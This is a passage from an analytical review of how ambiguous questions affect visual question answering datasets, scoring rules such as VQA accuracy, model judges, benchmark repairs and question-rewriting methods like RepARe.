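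The score for ambiguity in VQA v2 rose only from 95.2% to 96.5%. Almost every question in that sample was labeled ambiguous, so the network could score very high without learning anything about ambiguity. The rise from 75% to 90% for VizWiz is better evidence that the network had learned something, though only which questions workers would label as ambiguous.

### Disagreement as evidence of ambiguity

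Ten people can all answer an ambiguous question in the same way. Suppose that one person in ten would choose the less obvious reading, and that everyone who chooses a given reading writes the same answer. The chance that none of the ten workers chooses the less obvious one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Gurari and Grauman allow for one careless answer, so by their rule the question would count as agreed if no more than one worker chose it:

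0.9¹⁰ + (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.74

About three-quarters of such questions would therefore pass as clear. More workers would help if their choices were independent, but sighted people looking at the same photograph tend to notice the same things. If a blind person asks what colour the pillow is, meaning the one at the edge of their photograph, a hundred workers might all name the colour of the pillow that fills the middle.

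People can also disagree on clear questions, and this could be the larger problem. If 20 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, and people disagreed on 18 of those and on 30 of the 80 clear ones, they would disagree on 48 questions in total. That is close to the rate Gurari and Grauman found, but only 18 of the 48, or 38%, would be ambiguous. These numbers are invented too, and the true share could be much higher or lower, because it can't be worked out from the rate of disagreement alone.

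Careless answers are the easiest to deal with because they rarely match each other, so ignoring any answer that only one person gave removes most of them. This doesn't work for synonyms, since five people may write "sofa" and five "couch". It doesn't always work for poor images either, because five people may read a blurred dial as 400 and five as 450. An ambiguous question can split answers in the same way, for example between "daisy" and "purple". Someone has to look at what the answers mean and check the photograph to tell these cases apart.

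Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did this kind of checking when they filtered the 2019 data to make Ambiguous VQA, and found that many of the questions labelled ambiguous were only visually underspecified. This is strong evidence that the 81.3% does not measure how common ambiguity is. It is better understood as the share of disagreements that at least two of five crowd workers called ambiguous.

The 2019 labels are still useful for finding possibly ambiguous questions, because checking the questions on which people disagreed is much quicker than searching a whole dataset by hand. However, this method misses ambiguous questions that everyone read the same way, and a model may be most likely to answer those confidently without addressing the other reading. Disagreement also affects VQA accuracy, whatever its cause.

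### What blind people ask now

Blind people can now hold a conversation with a vision-language model about a picture instead of sending a single question. The best recent evidence on how they do so is a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which ran from October to December 2024. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report, covers 60 entries from six of the same participants, so it is not independent evidence.

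Participants in the full study asked 626 questions. The researchers judged 549 of these answerable from the photograph. In 28% of those, participants asked the application to read text, in 22% to identify something, and in 19% to confirm something, such as whether an object was present. Others concerned visual features such as colour. People still wanted many of the same things as in 2011, including help with food packets and clothes.

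Questions about reading text now outnumber identification questions, but the study's setup and participants may explain this more than any change in people's needs. The application described each photograph automatically before the user asked a question, which would often make "What is this?" unnecessary. The participants were also experienced, and Brady and colleagues had already seen a similar shift among the 25 heaviest users of the original service. Identification requests fell from 73% of these users' questions in their first week to 25% in their most recent week, when 46% asked for text.

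About 12% of the questions in the diary study were unanswerable, compared with 29% in VizWiz, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Participants in the diary study heard a description before they asked, so they could give up on a photograph that had clearly failed. The researchers decided which questions were answerable, whereas ten crowd workers did so in VizWiz. The researchers also called a question unanswerable when the visual context was "too ambiguous", as in blurred photographs and close-ups. In the terms used here, most of those questions would be visually underspecified.

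Participants often asked follow-up questions, but this doesn't show how often the application had misunderstood them. The researchers had told the model to keep its first description to one sentence, partly to encourage questions, and many follow-ups asked for more detail, such as the grams of sugar in a serving. Some people found it tiring to keep asking. One wrote, "It just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" and said she preferred applications that needed less prompting.

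Some ambiguity causes less trouble than it did in 2011 because people can now ask again. Someone who asks about a pillow and hears the wrong one described can correct the mistake in seconds, if the reply has enough detail to reveal it. A reply such as "The round pillow on the left is blue" might reveal the mistake, while "Blue" alone would not.

Unlike VizWiz, the diary study also recorded what information participants had wanted, through a short survey after each use. Researchers could compare those answers with the questions and the model's replies to estimate how often the model misinterpreted a question. The estimate would be imperfect because the goal was missing or unclear in 141 of the 551 entries, and participants recorded their goals only after hearing the replies.

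## What accuracy scores measure when a question has several answers

Whatever the reason ten people's answers differ, researchers need a rule for scoring a model's answer against them. The standard rule is VQA accuracy, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced with the first VQA dataset. If n of the people gave the same answer as the model, the model's score for that question is:

min(n/3, 1)

Software compares the answers as text. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it first converts capitals to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. The answers must then match exactly. Agrawal and colleagues avoided looser measures of similarity because these often group "left" with "right".

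### How the credit works out

The official score has one more step. The software leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. This makes a model's scores comparable with the scores Agrawal and colleagues report for people. In n of the ten rounds, the person left out gave the same answer as the model, so n − 1 matches remain. In the other 10 − n rounds, all n matches remain. The score is therefore:

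[n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10

| People who gave the model's answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 × 0 + 9 × 1/3) / 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | Every round gives 1 | 1 |

Suppose ten people see a picture of purple daisies and the question "What kind of flowers are these?" Five write "daisy", four write "purple" and one writes "flower". A model scores 1 for either "daisy" or "purple", regardless of which the asker meant, and 0.3 for "flower". "Purple daisies" would answer both meanings of the question, but it scores 0 because nobody wrote it. Asking "Do you mean the species or the colour?" also scores 0. So does "daisies", because the scoring software doesn't match plurals with singulars.

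Opposite answers to the same question can both get full marks. *Visual Question Answering*, a 2016 survey, found that for more than 13% of yes-or-no questions in the first VQA dataset, at least four people had answered "yes" and at least four "no". A model would get a perfect score on those questions by always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

### The highest possible score

If all ten people give different answers, no reply can score more than 0.3. Gurari and Grauman's counts imply that this happens for about 1% of questions in the first VQA dataset, and that the maximum is 0.6 for another 4%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that for about 13% of questions in VQA v2, no more than three people gave the same answer. If the two datasets are similar, the maximum is 0.9 for about 8% of questions, and a model that always gave the most common answer to each question would score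 about 97%.

Agrawal and colleagues report a human accuracy of 83.3%, with large differences between types of question: 96% on questions beginning "what sport", 70% on "what kind", 44% on "where" and 22% on "why". Some people surely made mistakes, but the 22% mostly reflects how many sensible answers a "why" question can have, since a person can't know which one the other workers will write.

A model trained on hundreds of thousands of these answers can learn what the workers tend to write. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2024) reports that the best VQA v2 score at the time was 84.03%, slightly above the human score on the first edition. The two datasets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but a model could pass the human score just by predicting the workers' most common answer more reliably than a person can.

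### Does the score reward guessing?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A reply earns credit only if it matches something one of the ten people wrote.
2. Those people had to write a brief phrase and could not ask anything, so a clarification question will not match, and a list of answers rarely will.
3. A guess might match. Its expected score is therefore above zero, however unsure the model is, while the expected score for asking is zero.
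4. Developers train and choose models partly by their scores.

If all four are true, developers are rewarding models for picking the reading that most of the crowd would pick and not mentioning any other. For example, a model that assigns only a 20% chance to four people having written "daisy" still has an expected score of at least 0.2 if it answers "daisy". Deducting points for wrong answers would discourage some wild guesses, but it wouldn't help with the daisies, because the score already counts both guesses as right.

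VizWiz is an exception to the second premise because "unanswerable" is one of its reference answers, so a model can earn credit by declining to answer. It also provides some evidence for the fourth premise. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that models that had learned to answer "unanswerable" from VizWiz also did so on VQA v2 and two other datasets, where every question should have an answer and this reply earned no credit.

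*Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* describes earlier work that trained models towards the most frequent answer to maximize VQA accuracy. The fourth premise is probably weaker for current vision-language models, whose developers also train them on conversations and other tasks. VQA accuracy may have little influence on how these models behave. It would still be a poor measure of how well they handle ambiguity, because direct answers to questions with missing context are often confident and wrong, as *Clarify or Answer* notes.

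The best defence of the formula is that its designers wanted it to tolerate varied answers. VQA's evaluation page calls it "robust to inter-human variability in phrasing the answers", and Bhattacharya and colleagues describe such scores as an attempt to reduce the problem of differing answers. Giving full marks to both "daisy" and "purple" is more lenient than accepting only the more popular answer.

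Average scores can rank models fairly even if some individual scores make little sense. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are ambiguous and two models both guess on them, they will get similar credit for those questions, so any difference between their averages will come mainly from the other 90%. Researchers can also tell every model to reply with a short phrase, so that none loses marks for answering in the wrong format.

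This defence works for comparing how well models recognise what is in a picture, provided that they all guess when a question is ambiguous. It fails if one of them asks for clarification instead. Suppose 10% of a test's questions are ambiguous, and two models each score 90% on the clear ones. The first guesses on the ambiguous questions and scores 90% on those too, while the second asks for clarification and scores 0. Their overall scores are 90% and 81%. Adding more questions would only make researchers more confident in the 9-point gap, although the second model would serve some users better.

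### Correct answers that score zero

String matching also rejects many direct answers that people would accept. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 model answers that matched at most one reference but that at least four of five human raters had called correct. They sorted these by the reason for the mismatch, and some answers had more than one:

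| Reason | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|
| Several answers are possible, often about different aspects of the scene | 34% |
| Too much or too little detail, or too many words | 28% |
| Synonym | 21% |
| Broad or bad question, or a generic reply | 18% |
| The human raters were wrong | 8% |
| Same word in another form, or a difference in formatting | 6% |
| One answer is a broader category than the other | 5% |
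| The model replied "unknown" | 4% |
| The question could refer to several objects | 2% |

An example of the first category is "What are the sticks for?", asked about a picture of people on skis, with the answers "balance", "pushing" and "skating". Only 2% of cases were clearly about which object the question meant, but Mañas and colleagues suspect that many more of these were counted in the first category. The table covers only correct answers that had scored badly, so it leaves out cases like "daisy" and "purple", where the model gets a full score but the asker may still get the wrong information.

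### Changing the formula

The simplest alternative is to keep only the most common answer and require an exact match. In the daisy example, "daisy" would score 1 and "purple" 0. This treats the majority's reading of the question as the only valid one.

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle et al., 2018) scores a model's answer by dividing the number of people who gave it by the number who gave the most common answer. If five people answer "daisy", four "purple" and one "flower", those answers score 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The most common answer always scores 1, so a perfect score is always possible. When all ten answers differ, any of them scores 1.

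They then multiply this by a measure of how much people agreed, which is 1 when everyone gave the same answer and 0 when all the answers differed. This gives questions with a lot of disagreement less influence on the average. It also brings back a limit on the average score a model can reach, much lower than the one under VQA accuracy. Even after very similar answers were merged, average agreement, and therefore the highest possible average score, was 76% for VQA v2 and 54% for VizWiz.

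The merging step uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. With a loose threshold, it treated an example where people split between "yes" and "no" as complete agreement. This problem led Agrawal and colleagues to prefer exact matching.

### Using language models as judges

Mañas and colleagues proposed LAVE, a model judge that compares a reply with the reference answers by meaning. Researchers give a language model the question, the references, the reply, and eight worked examples. It writes a short explanation and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which they convert to a score:

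s = (r − 1)/2

LAVE scores a reply 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for ambiguous questions and incomplete answers. It drops reference answers given less than a quarter as often as the most common one. In the daisy example, this removes "flower", which was given once while the most common answer was given five times, but keeps "daisy" and "purple".

To test LAVE, Mañas and colleagues collected human ratings of about 22,100 answers from four models on three datasets. LAVE's scores followed the human ratings more closely than VQA accuracy did with each of the three language models used as the judge. Two measures that compare embeddings did worse than VQA accuracy. The human ratings were not very consistent, with agreement of 62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers attribute this partly to ambiguous questions and answers.

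A judge like this would probably accept "purple daisies", because that reply contains both remaining reference answers. It would probably give the lowest rating to a clarification question, which contains neither. Its ratings also can't show whether the asker wanted "daisy". The human raters didn't know that, so closer agreement with them would not fix the problem.

Later judges can recognise other kinds of reply. In *AmbiSteer*, the judge identifies whether a reply asks for clarification or lists several possibilities, and two people checked 100 replies from each of two datasets. On ClearVQA, the people agreed with each other on 97% of replies, and the judge agreed with each of them on 90% to 91%. On AQuA, the two figures were closer, at 91% and 89% to 90%. But a reply can list three buses and get all their colours wrong, so a person had to check the facts separately.

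Judges can also be consistently wrong. *M³-Test* (2026) uses a judge to mark models' replies to questions with several changes made at once. A review of 71 failures, chosen because a single wrong mark would have changed the result for the question, upheld 63 of them. The judge gave exactly the same marks when it marked all the recorded failures again, so repeating the marking did not reveal the eight mistakes.

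A judge's accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another. Guo used two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in image-recognition benchmarks, counting a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This method found 68% of the wrong labels in one set of images, but only one of the 14 that a human annotator had identified in a sample from another benchmark, ImageNet-A. Researchers who use a judge to grade answers to ambiguous questions should therefore check it on a sample of those questions.

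### Separate references, or fewer ambiguous questions

A dataset can also store a separate reference answer for each reading, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did for Ambiguous VQA. For the daisies, the references would be "daisy" for species and "purple" for colour. A researcher could then give half marks for answering one reading and full marks for answering both. If the dataset also recorded what the asker meant, the researcher could check whether the reply answered the intended question.

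This is more informative than counting matches with ten unsorted answers, but it takes more work, and the annotators may miss a reading. Giving full marks only for covering every reading would also encourage long replies. Scoring clarification questions takes a further step. *Clarify or Answer*, for example, has a simulated user reply and then scores the final answer. Other measures assess whether the model asked at the right time or chose a suitable kind of response.

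Benchmark builders could instead remove ambiguous questions. AdVQA, a dataset of questions that models had answered incorrectly, includes a question only if at least two people judged it valid and answerable from the image. Guo found that at most four out of ten people gave the most common answer for 10.5% of AdVQA's questions, compared with 19.2% of VQA v2's, and suggests that the extra check removed ambiguous questions. The datasets also use different images, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

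VQA-CE, another difficult set, consists of VQA v2 questions on which simple shortcuts fail. For 40% of them, fewer than half of the ten annotators gave the official answer. A set built from questions that models get wrong can therefore include questions with unreliable answers unless someone checks them.

Removing ambiguous questions makes sense when testing visual recognition or counting, but a test of an assistant would then lack questions that real users will ask. Keeping ambiguous questions in a separate set with its own scoring would avoid mixing their results with those for clear questions.

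### What happens when researchers repair a benchmark

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) tests how repairing benchmarks changes scores. In knowledge-based VQA, the model must identify something in the image and then find a fact about it, for example in Wikipedia. The paper's audit classified 59% of questions in E-VQA and 47% in InfoSeek, two such benchmarks, as underspecified, meaning that several answers would be plausible. This category includes questions whose plausible answers differ in detail, as well as ambiguous questions.

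The researchers checked each answer against the text that came with the benchmark. They removed items whose answers the text didn't support, corrected answers it contradicted, and slightly changed questions that allowed other answers. For example, the expected answer to a question about an animal's mating period was "spring", but the text also supported "April to June", so they changed the question to ask for the season.

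In the subsets for which they report changes, they reworded 76.1% of InfoSeek questions and 48.5% of E-VQA questions. They changed 38.8% of the answers in InfoSeek but only 2.9% in E-VQA. They then tested the same systems on the same items before and after the repairs:

| System | InfoSeek before | InfoSeek after | E-VQA before | E-VQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
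| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| CoMeM | 24.3 | 23.5 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.4 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

On InfoSeek, IBA overtook ReflectiVA and narrowed its gap to Wiki-PRF from 10.4 points to 1.2, so averages can rank models incorrectly when questions are faulty. On E-VQA, nearly half the questions were reworded, but no score changed by more than 1.2 points and the ranking stayed the same. Some of the same researchers worked on both IBA and the audit, so a repair of the questions by an independent group would be a useful check.

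Rewording had a larger effect when a system had already selected a passage about the correct subject. Among the InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight had done so, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% on the 353 where only the question was changed, but barely changed on the 70 where only the answer was changed. Clearer wording is unlikely to help when the passage is about the wrong subject. This may partly explain the small changes on E-VQA, where the first search result was the right article only 13.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% on InfoSeek.

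Two people used the supporting text to answer a sample of the repaired questions, and their answers matched the references about 92% of the time. Some of the remaining questions were still ambiguous. One was about the country in which people had thought a certain castle was as good as any other, which could mean the country where those people lived or the country where the other castles stood.

The audit also found that most images showed only one relevant object, so the systems seldom had to work out which one a question referred to. When the researchers added a second picture beside the original, IBA's accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 40.1% to between 21% and 22%, while people answered 86% to 90% of a sample correctly. Part of the fall is due to the new layout, since even adding a blank panel made it harder to find the right article. The original scores are still weak evidence of how these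 systems would handle a photograph of several fish.

Benchmarks without images have similar faults. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers and ambiguous or unanswerable questions in popular datasets that test whether systems can answer from structured databases.

### How much of the remaining error comes from the questions

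Guo recently evaluated six open models, none among the strongest available, on 50,000 questions from VQA v2. Their VQA accuracy ranged from 74.2% to 80.2%. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people who answered the question gave it. For example, the official answer to "What is this man doing?" was "dissecting worm", which only two people had written. All six models failed on this question, although one answered "examining specimen" and one of the ten people had written "examining".

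About 19% of official answers were disputed. For the median model, 44% of the questions it failed had disputed answers, and among the questions all six models failed, the share was 66%. These last two figures count a reply as a failure if it doesn't match the official answer exactly. Under a rule closer to VQA accuracy, where a model fails if fewer than three people gave its answer, 77% of the questions all six failed had disputed answers.

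These numbers allow a rough estimate. Each model failed about a third of the questions under exact matching, so its failure rates were approximately:

disputed: 0.44 × 0.33 / 0.19 ≈ 76%

undisputed: 0.56 × 0.33 / 0.81 ≈ 23%

If the models had failed disputed questions as rarely as undisputed ones, 23% of the time, their overall failure rate would have been 23% instead of 33%. By this estimate, about 30% of the failures are linked to disputed answers. Ambiguity would account for only some of these, because answers also differ when people use synonyms or when a question is hard. But Guo's definition also misses some ambiguous questions. The daisy question would not count as disputed, since exactly half of the people wrote "daisy".

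*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) separates ambiguity from wrong labels, but only for pairs of yes-or-no questions. Three models re-examined 3,202 pairs that another model had apparently failed, without seeing the stored labels. They disagreed with the labels in 62% of cases, upheld the failure in 28%, and found the questions ambiguous or reached no majority in 9.5%. The three models may share mistakes. The 9.5% figure could also be quite different for questions like "What kind of flowers are these?", because yes-or-no questions leave less room for visible disagreement.

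Differing reference answers are probably a bigger problem for VizWiz scores than for VQA v2 scores. The ten answers to each VizWiz question are rarely identical, while Jolly and colleagues found complete agreement on 33% of VQA v2 questions. Clearer questions would fix only part of this problem, because poor photographs also cause disagreement and, as Gurari and colleagues point out, exact matching understates how often people agree.

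Human accuracy isn't a fixed target for models either, because it depends on the conditions under which people answer. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 120 people answered 960 two-option questions from ten benchmarks under different conditions. Online participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and had unlimited time to view the image got 81.0% right, and the share of questions on which everyone agreed rose from 21.6% to 44.8%. Thirteen of 20 models scored higher than the first group, and six scored higher than the second. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 benchmark reports and found that 52 gave no human score and only one of the others stated a time limit.

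## Grouping answers by reading and rewriting the question

Scoring each reading of a question separately requires deciding which answers belong to which reading. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had people group the answers this way for Ambiguous VQA, then trained a model to write a question that fits a given answer. Later methods rewrite the question before answering it, mainly to help the model answer correctly, and like the earlier work they don't involve asking the user what they meant.

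### How annotators built Ambiguous VQA

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues started with VQA v2 questions that crowd workers had labelled ambiguous in 2019. There were too many to check by hand, so they used software to rank them. The software converted each answer into a vector using GloVe, a set of word embeddings, and averaged the word vectors if an answer had several words. It then grouped the answers with K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into k groups of close neighbours, trying increasing values of k. A grouping scored higher if its groups were tight and lower for each extra group, so "cat" and "feline" would tend to end up together.

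The researchers prioritized questions whose answers formed groups of similar size, because a very small group is often a single bad answer. They removed questions whose only answers were "yes" and "no", since both answer the same question. This assumption is usually right, but the filter misses some ambiguity. If a picture shows one dog asleep and another awake, people may disagree about "Is the dog asleep?" because they have different dogs in mind.

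Annotators then saw the image, the question and the answers in their draft groups, each with its own editable copy of the question. They had three tasks:

1. Decide whether the answers address different questions, and skip the example if they don't.
2. Drag the answers into groups according to the question they address, and delete any spam.
3. Edit each copy of the question as little as possible, so that it fits its own group of answers and no other.

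Crowd workers went through 1,249 examples, skipped 942 and marked 307 as ambiguous. At least one researcher then checked those 307. The researchers discarded questions that couldn't be answered from the image or that had fewer than two usable answers, and corrected the grammar of some rewrites. The finished dataset, which includes some examples from a pilot, has 241 questions, 629 rewritten questions and 1,820 answers, or about 2.6 rewrites per question and 2.9 answers per rewrite.

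So workers skipped three-quarters of the examples, even though earlier workers had labelled them ambiguous and the software had ranked them as promising.

In pilot studies, two local annotators agreed 79.5% of the time on which questions were ambiguous, and five crowd workers who labelled 41 examples agreed 73.5% of the time on average, with pairs ranging from 62.5% to 80%. The local annotators had marked 28 of those 41 as ambiguous. If agreement means the share of matching labels, two people who each marked 28 of the 41 at random would agree about 57% of the time.

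People agreed more closely on how to group the answers. To measure this, the researchers matched one person's groups with another's and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of answers in one person's group that also appear in the matching group, and R is the share of answers in the matching group that also appear in the first. The average was 92.2 for the local annotators and 88.4 for the crowd workers.

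In the main round, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't collect repeated judgements of the same example, and they checked only the examples that a worker had marked as ambiguous. If a worker noticed only one reading and skipped the question, it stayed out of the dataset.

The dataset is also small, with 211 questions for testing and 30 for development. If a model answers half of the test questions correctly, its accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The questions come from the VQA v2 training set. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues retrained part of their own system without them, but other researchers may be testing models that have already trained on these images and answers.

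### Reasons for ambiguity

The researchers labelled each question with the reasons it was ambiguous. The 12 possible reasons fall into three broad categories, and many of their names come from PropBank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have labelled the role of each phrase.

- **Property-based** questions ask about location, time or kind, where an object or event has several properties that people could report.
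- **Dynamic** questions ask about an event's cause, purpose, goal, direction or manner.
- **Pragmatic and other** reasons include a choice between several options, doubt about which items to group together, visual uncertainty and plain mistakes.

When asked "Where is the fan?", one person answered "on table" and another gave the left side of the kitchen counter. The first answer tells us what the fan is standing on, and the second gives its position in the room. Asking either "What is the fan standing on?" or "Which part of the kitchen is the fan in?" would make clear which answer is wanted.

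Some questions don't specify what kind of answer is expected. For example, people described a woman's top as "white", "sweater" and "long sleeve". A rewriter could ask what colour the top is, what type of garment it is, or how long its sleeves are. Each of these questions fits only one of the answers.

"Why" questions can often be read as asking for either a cause or a purpose. For the joke in the paper's title, "a dog chased it" would give a cause for the chicken crossing the road, while "to get to the other side" gives a purpose. "What made the chicken cross?" allows only a cause. Answers can also differ when everyone gives a cause. Asked why something in a picture was blue and green, people wrote "photosynthesis", "cold" and "it's vegetables".

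The most common reasons for ambiguity were location, kind and a choice between several options, as when someone asks the colour of a multicoloured object.

Some of the categories don't fit the definition of ambiguity used here. Answers to questions about time often differ only in detail, such as "morning" and "8am". These illustrate Testoni and colleagues' objection to the dataset better than the bus question did. The scheme also includes a question about the location of a wine bottle, which people answered with "not visible" and "empty", and one about the height of some water, which one person answered with "rain water". A question can have several labels, so some of these may also be ambiguous, but the number of questions that fit the definition is probably below 241.

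### Writing a question that fits the answer

A VQA model takes an image v and a question q and estimates p(a | v, q), the probability of an answer a. The rewriting model instead takes the image and an answer and estimates p(q | v, a), the probability of a question. Given the image of the daisies and the answer "purple", it should write something like "What color are the flowers?"

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their question generator from ViLT, which combines the image and the answer into one set of vectors, and T5, a language model that turns those vectors into a question. They trained it on ordinary VQA v2 questions but not on any of the 629 rewrites. For a question answered with both "daisy" and "purple", the training target would be the original wording in both cases. The model can still learn to separate the two answers because, across the training set, "purple" is mostly the answer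 to questions that mention colour.

Many questions can have the same answer. "Purple" could also be the colour of the base of a bottle in the same picture. To keep the model on topic, the researchers required each rewritten question to include at least one noun phrase from the original. Without this rule, the model turned "Where are the people sitting?", with the answer "park", into "What kind of park is this?" With the rule, it wrote "Where are the people?", which stays on topic but is no clearer than the original, since "on a bench" would still be a good answer.

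Standard similarity measures don't show whether a rewrite is clearer. A model that copied the original question would score perfectly against it without removing any ambiguity. *LaViSA* (2026), a benchmark of 1,503 items that pair ambiguous sentences with images, has models choose from two or three sentences rather than write a clearer one, because the results of a writing task would depend on the choice of measure.

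### Can the model group answers by reading?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether the rewriting model had learned which answers belong together. They used K-means to sort the model's internal vectors for the answers into the same number of groups as the annotators had used, then compared the two groupings.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People, in the pilot | 88.4 |
| Rewriting model's vectors | 79.0 |
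| All answers in one group | 76.3 |
| Draft groups from GloVe | 72.4 |
| Every answer in its own group | 61.1 |
| ViLT's vectors alone | 60.1 |
| Random groups | 59.4 |

The model beat the method of putting every answer in one group by only 2.7 points, and the researchers report no margin of error. The model also had the advantage of using the true number of groups, which the single-group method does not use. The human score comes from different examples, so it is only a rough target.

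However, the scoring favors the single group. It compares only groups that have a match, so putting all the answers together lowers precision but gives perfect recall, even though it erases every distinction between readings. The comparison with ViLT's vectors is more informative because both methods were given the number of groups. The 19-point difference suggests that training the model to write questions, T5's earlier training, or both added useful information to its vectors. It doesn't show that the model could find the readings of a new question by itself.

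### The test with distractor answers

The most direct test of the rewrites used 100 examples, each with an original question, a rewrite by a person and a rewrite by the model. The researchers paired each of these three questions with the answer the rewrites were meant to fit and with a distractor, an answer from another group. Crowd workers rated whether each answer was appropriate to the question, for a total of 600 ratings.

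A clearer question should make the intended answer acceptable and the distractor unacceptable, while the original question should allow both.

For the original questions, there was no statistically significant difference in how often workers accepted the intended answer and the distractor. When either a person or the model had rewritten the question, workers accepted the intended answer significantly more often than the distractor. They accepted the intended answer slightly less often for the model's rewrites than for people's.

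This is good evidence that the model can write less ambiguous questions when given an answer from the right group. In practice, a system would have to obtain such answers first, and it would need several different ones to find several readings. If a VQA model answers only "purple", the rewriter has no information suggesting that the question could be about species.

Even then, it would miss ambiguity that doesn't change the answer, as with the three red buses.

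Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020), in *Rephrasing visual questions by specifying the entropy of the answer distribution*, had earlier trained a model to rewrite a question to a chosen level of ambiguity. They defined ambiguity as a VQA model's uncertainty about the answer, measured by the entropy of its predicted answer distribution. They found it harder to increase a question's ambiguity than to reduce it. This definition needs no human labels, but as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, it doesn't separate ambiguous wording from visual ambiguity. The word "kind" raises the entropy, but so would a blurred oven dial.

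### RepARe: adding visual details first

*Rephrase, Augment, Reason* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2023) introduced RepARe, which uses a vision-language model to add details from the image to the question, then has the same model answer the rewritten question. For example, it changed "What color wetsuit is he wearing?" to "What color is the wetsuit of the person riding the wave on the surfboard?" The method needs neither a known answer nor further training.

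The steps are:

1. Software extracts the key words from the question. The model also writes a caption, explains how it would answer, and lists the objects that its explanation relies on.
2. The model describes each of those objects from the image.
3. Its language component, working without the image, combines these details with the question to write four new versions. A separate program discards any that contradict the original.
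4. The model answers all five questions, including the original, and RepARe keeps the question whose answer has the highest probability.

It chooses the question qᵢ and answer aᵢ with the highest p(aᵢ | v, qᵢ). This assumes that a question the model answers confidently is easier for it, so the answer is more likely to be correct.

Prasad and colleagues tried this on open models from 2023. On VQA v2, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 66.4% for one version of BLIP-2 and by 1.1 points for LLaVA-1.5. On VizWiz, the smaller version of MiniGPT-4 rose from 29.9% to 37.8%, while the other two models gained 3.5 and 2.4 points. Paraphrasing the questions alone raised the same BLIP-2 model's VQA v2 score to only 62.9%, so the added details seem to matter.

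### Do the gains come from resolving ambiguity?

RepARe's accuracy gains probably don't come mostly from settling what people meant by a question. People disagree most about the "other" questions in VQA v2, which include those about kinds, places and reasons, so one would expect a larger gain on these if they did. But for the smaller BLIP-2 and both versions of MiniGPT-4, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 1.6 points on "other" questions, compared with 5.5 to 9.9 points on number questions. VQA accuracy may understate the benefit, though, because an answer based on either reading often gets full marks.

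The rewritten questions put information from the image into words, and some of the gain comes from the language component using that information. When Prasad and colleagues removed the image, BLIP-2 scored 32.8% on the original VQA v2 questions and 40.5% on the rewritten ones.

Sometimes the rewrites contained the answer. One question asked what the men facing the camera were all wearing, and the rewrite included "the same pair of sunglasses". This happened in 7 of 100 rewrites for A-OKVQA, a benchmark that requires general knowledge, where BLIP-2's gain was 3 points. Prasad and colleagues argue that this isn't cheating, since the model found the sunglasses itself. That seems fair, but putting the answer in the question is different from clarifying the question.

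The selection step is also a poor way to choose between readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model rewrites the daisy question in two ways. It gives "purple" a probability of 0.95 when the question asks about colour, and "daisy" 0.7 when the question asks about species. RepARe will choose colour because that question is easier, whatever the user wanted. If a question says "he" about a picture of two men, RepARe may choose the man whose clothes are easier to see.

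RepARe takes more computation than answering directly, since the model has to describe the image, write new candidate questions and answer each one. Accuracy levelled off at around 10 to 15 candidates, and choosing among 15 was harder than choosing among fewer.

### Later work on rewriting

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, check a model's answer to a user's question by asking the model new questions that should have the same answer. A smaller model writes the new questions. If the first model answers them differently, its original answer is more likely to be wrong. The method works even though many of the new questions aren't true rephrasings.

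Consistency is weaker evidence that the model understood the user. If the first model answers "purple" to a question about the daisies, the smaller model may rewrite the question as "What color are the flowers?", which "purple" answers correctly. The first model would then look reliable even if the user wanted to know the species.

The largest recent test of rewritten questions is HAERAE-Vision, from *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026). They collected 86,052 questions with images from Korean websites and kept 653. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote each question using the image and web search, and three people checked the results. One user had written, in effect, "How do I remove this?", and the rewrite identified "this" as the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

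A model judge scored the answers against checklists based on answers from the websites. The researchers favoured questions that had attracted a lot of attention or whose asker had accepted an answer, so the checklists are sometimes closer to what the user wanted than answers from ten strangers would be.

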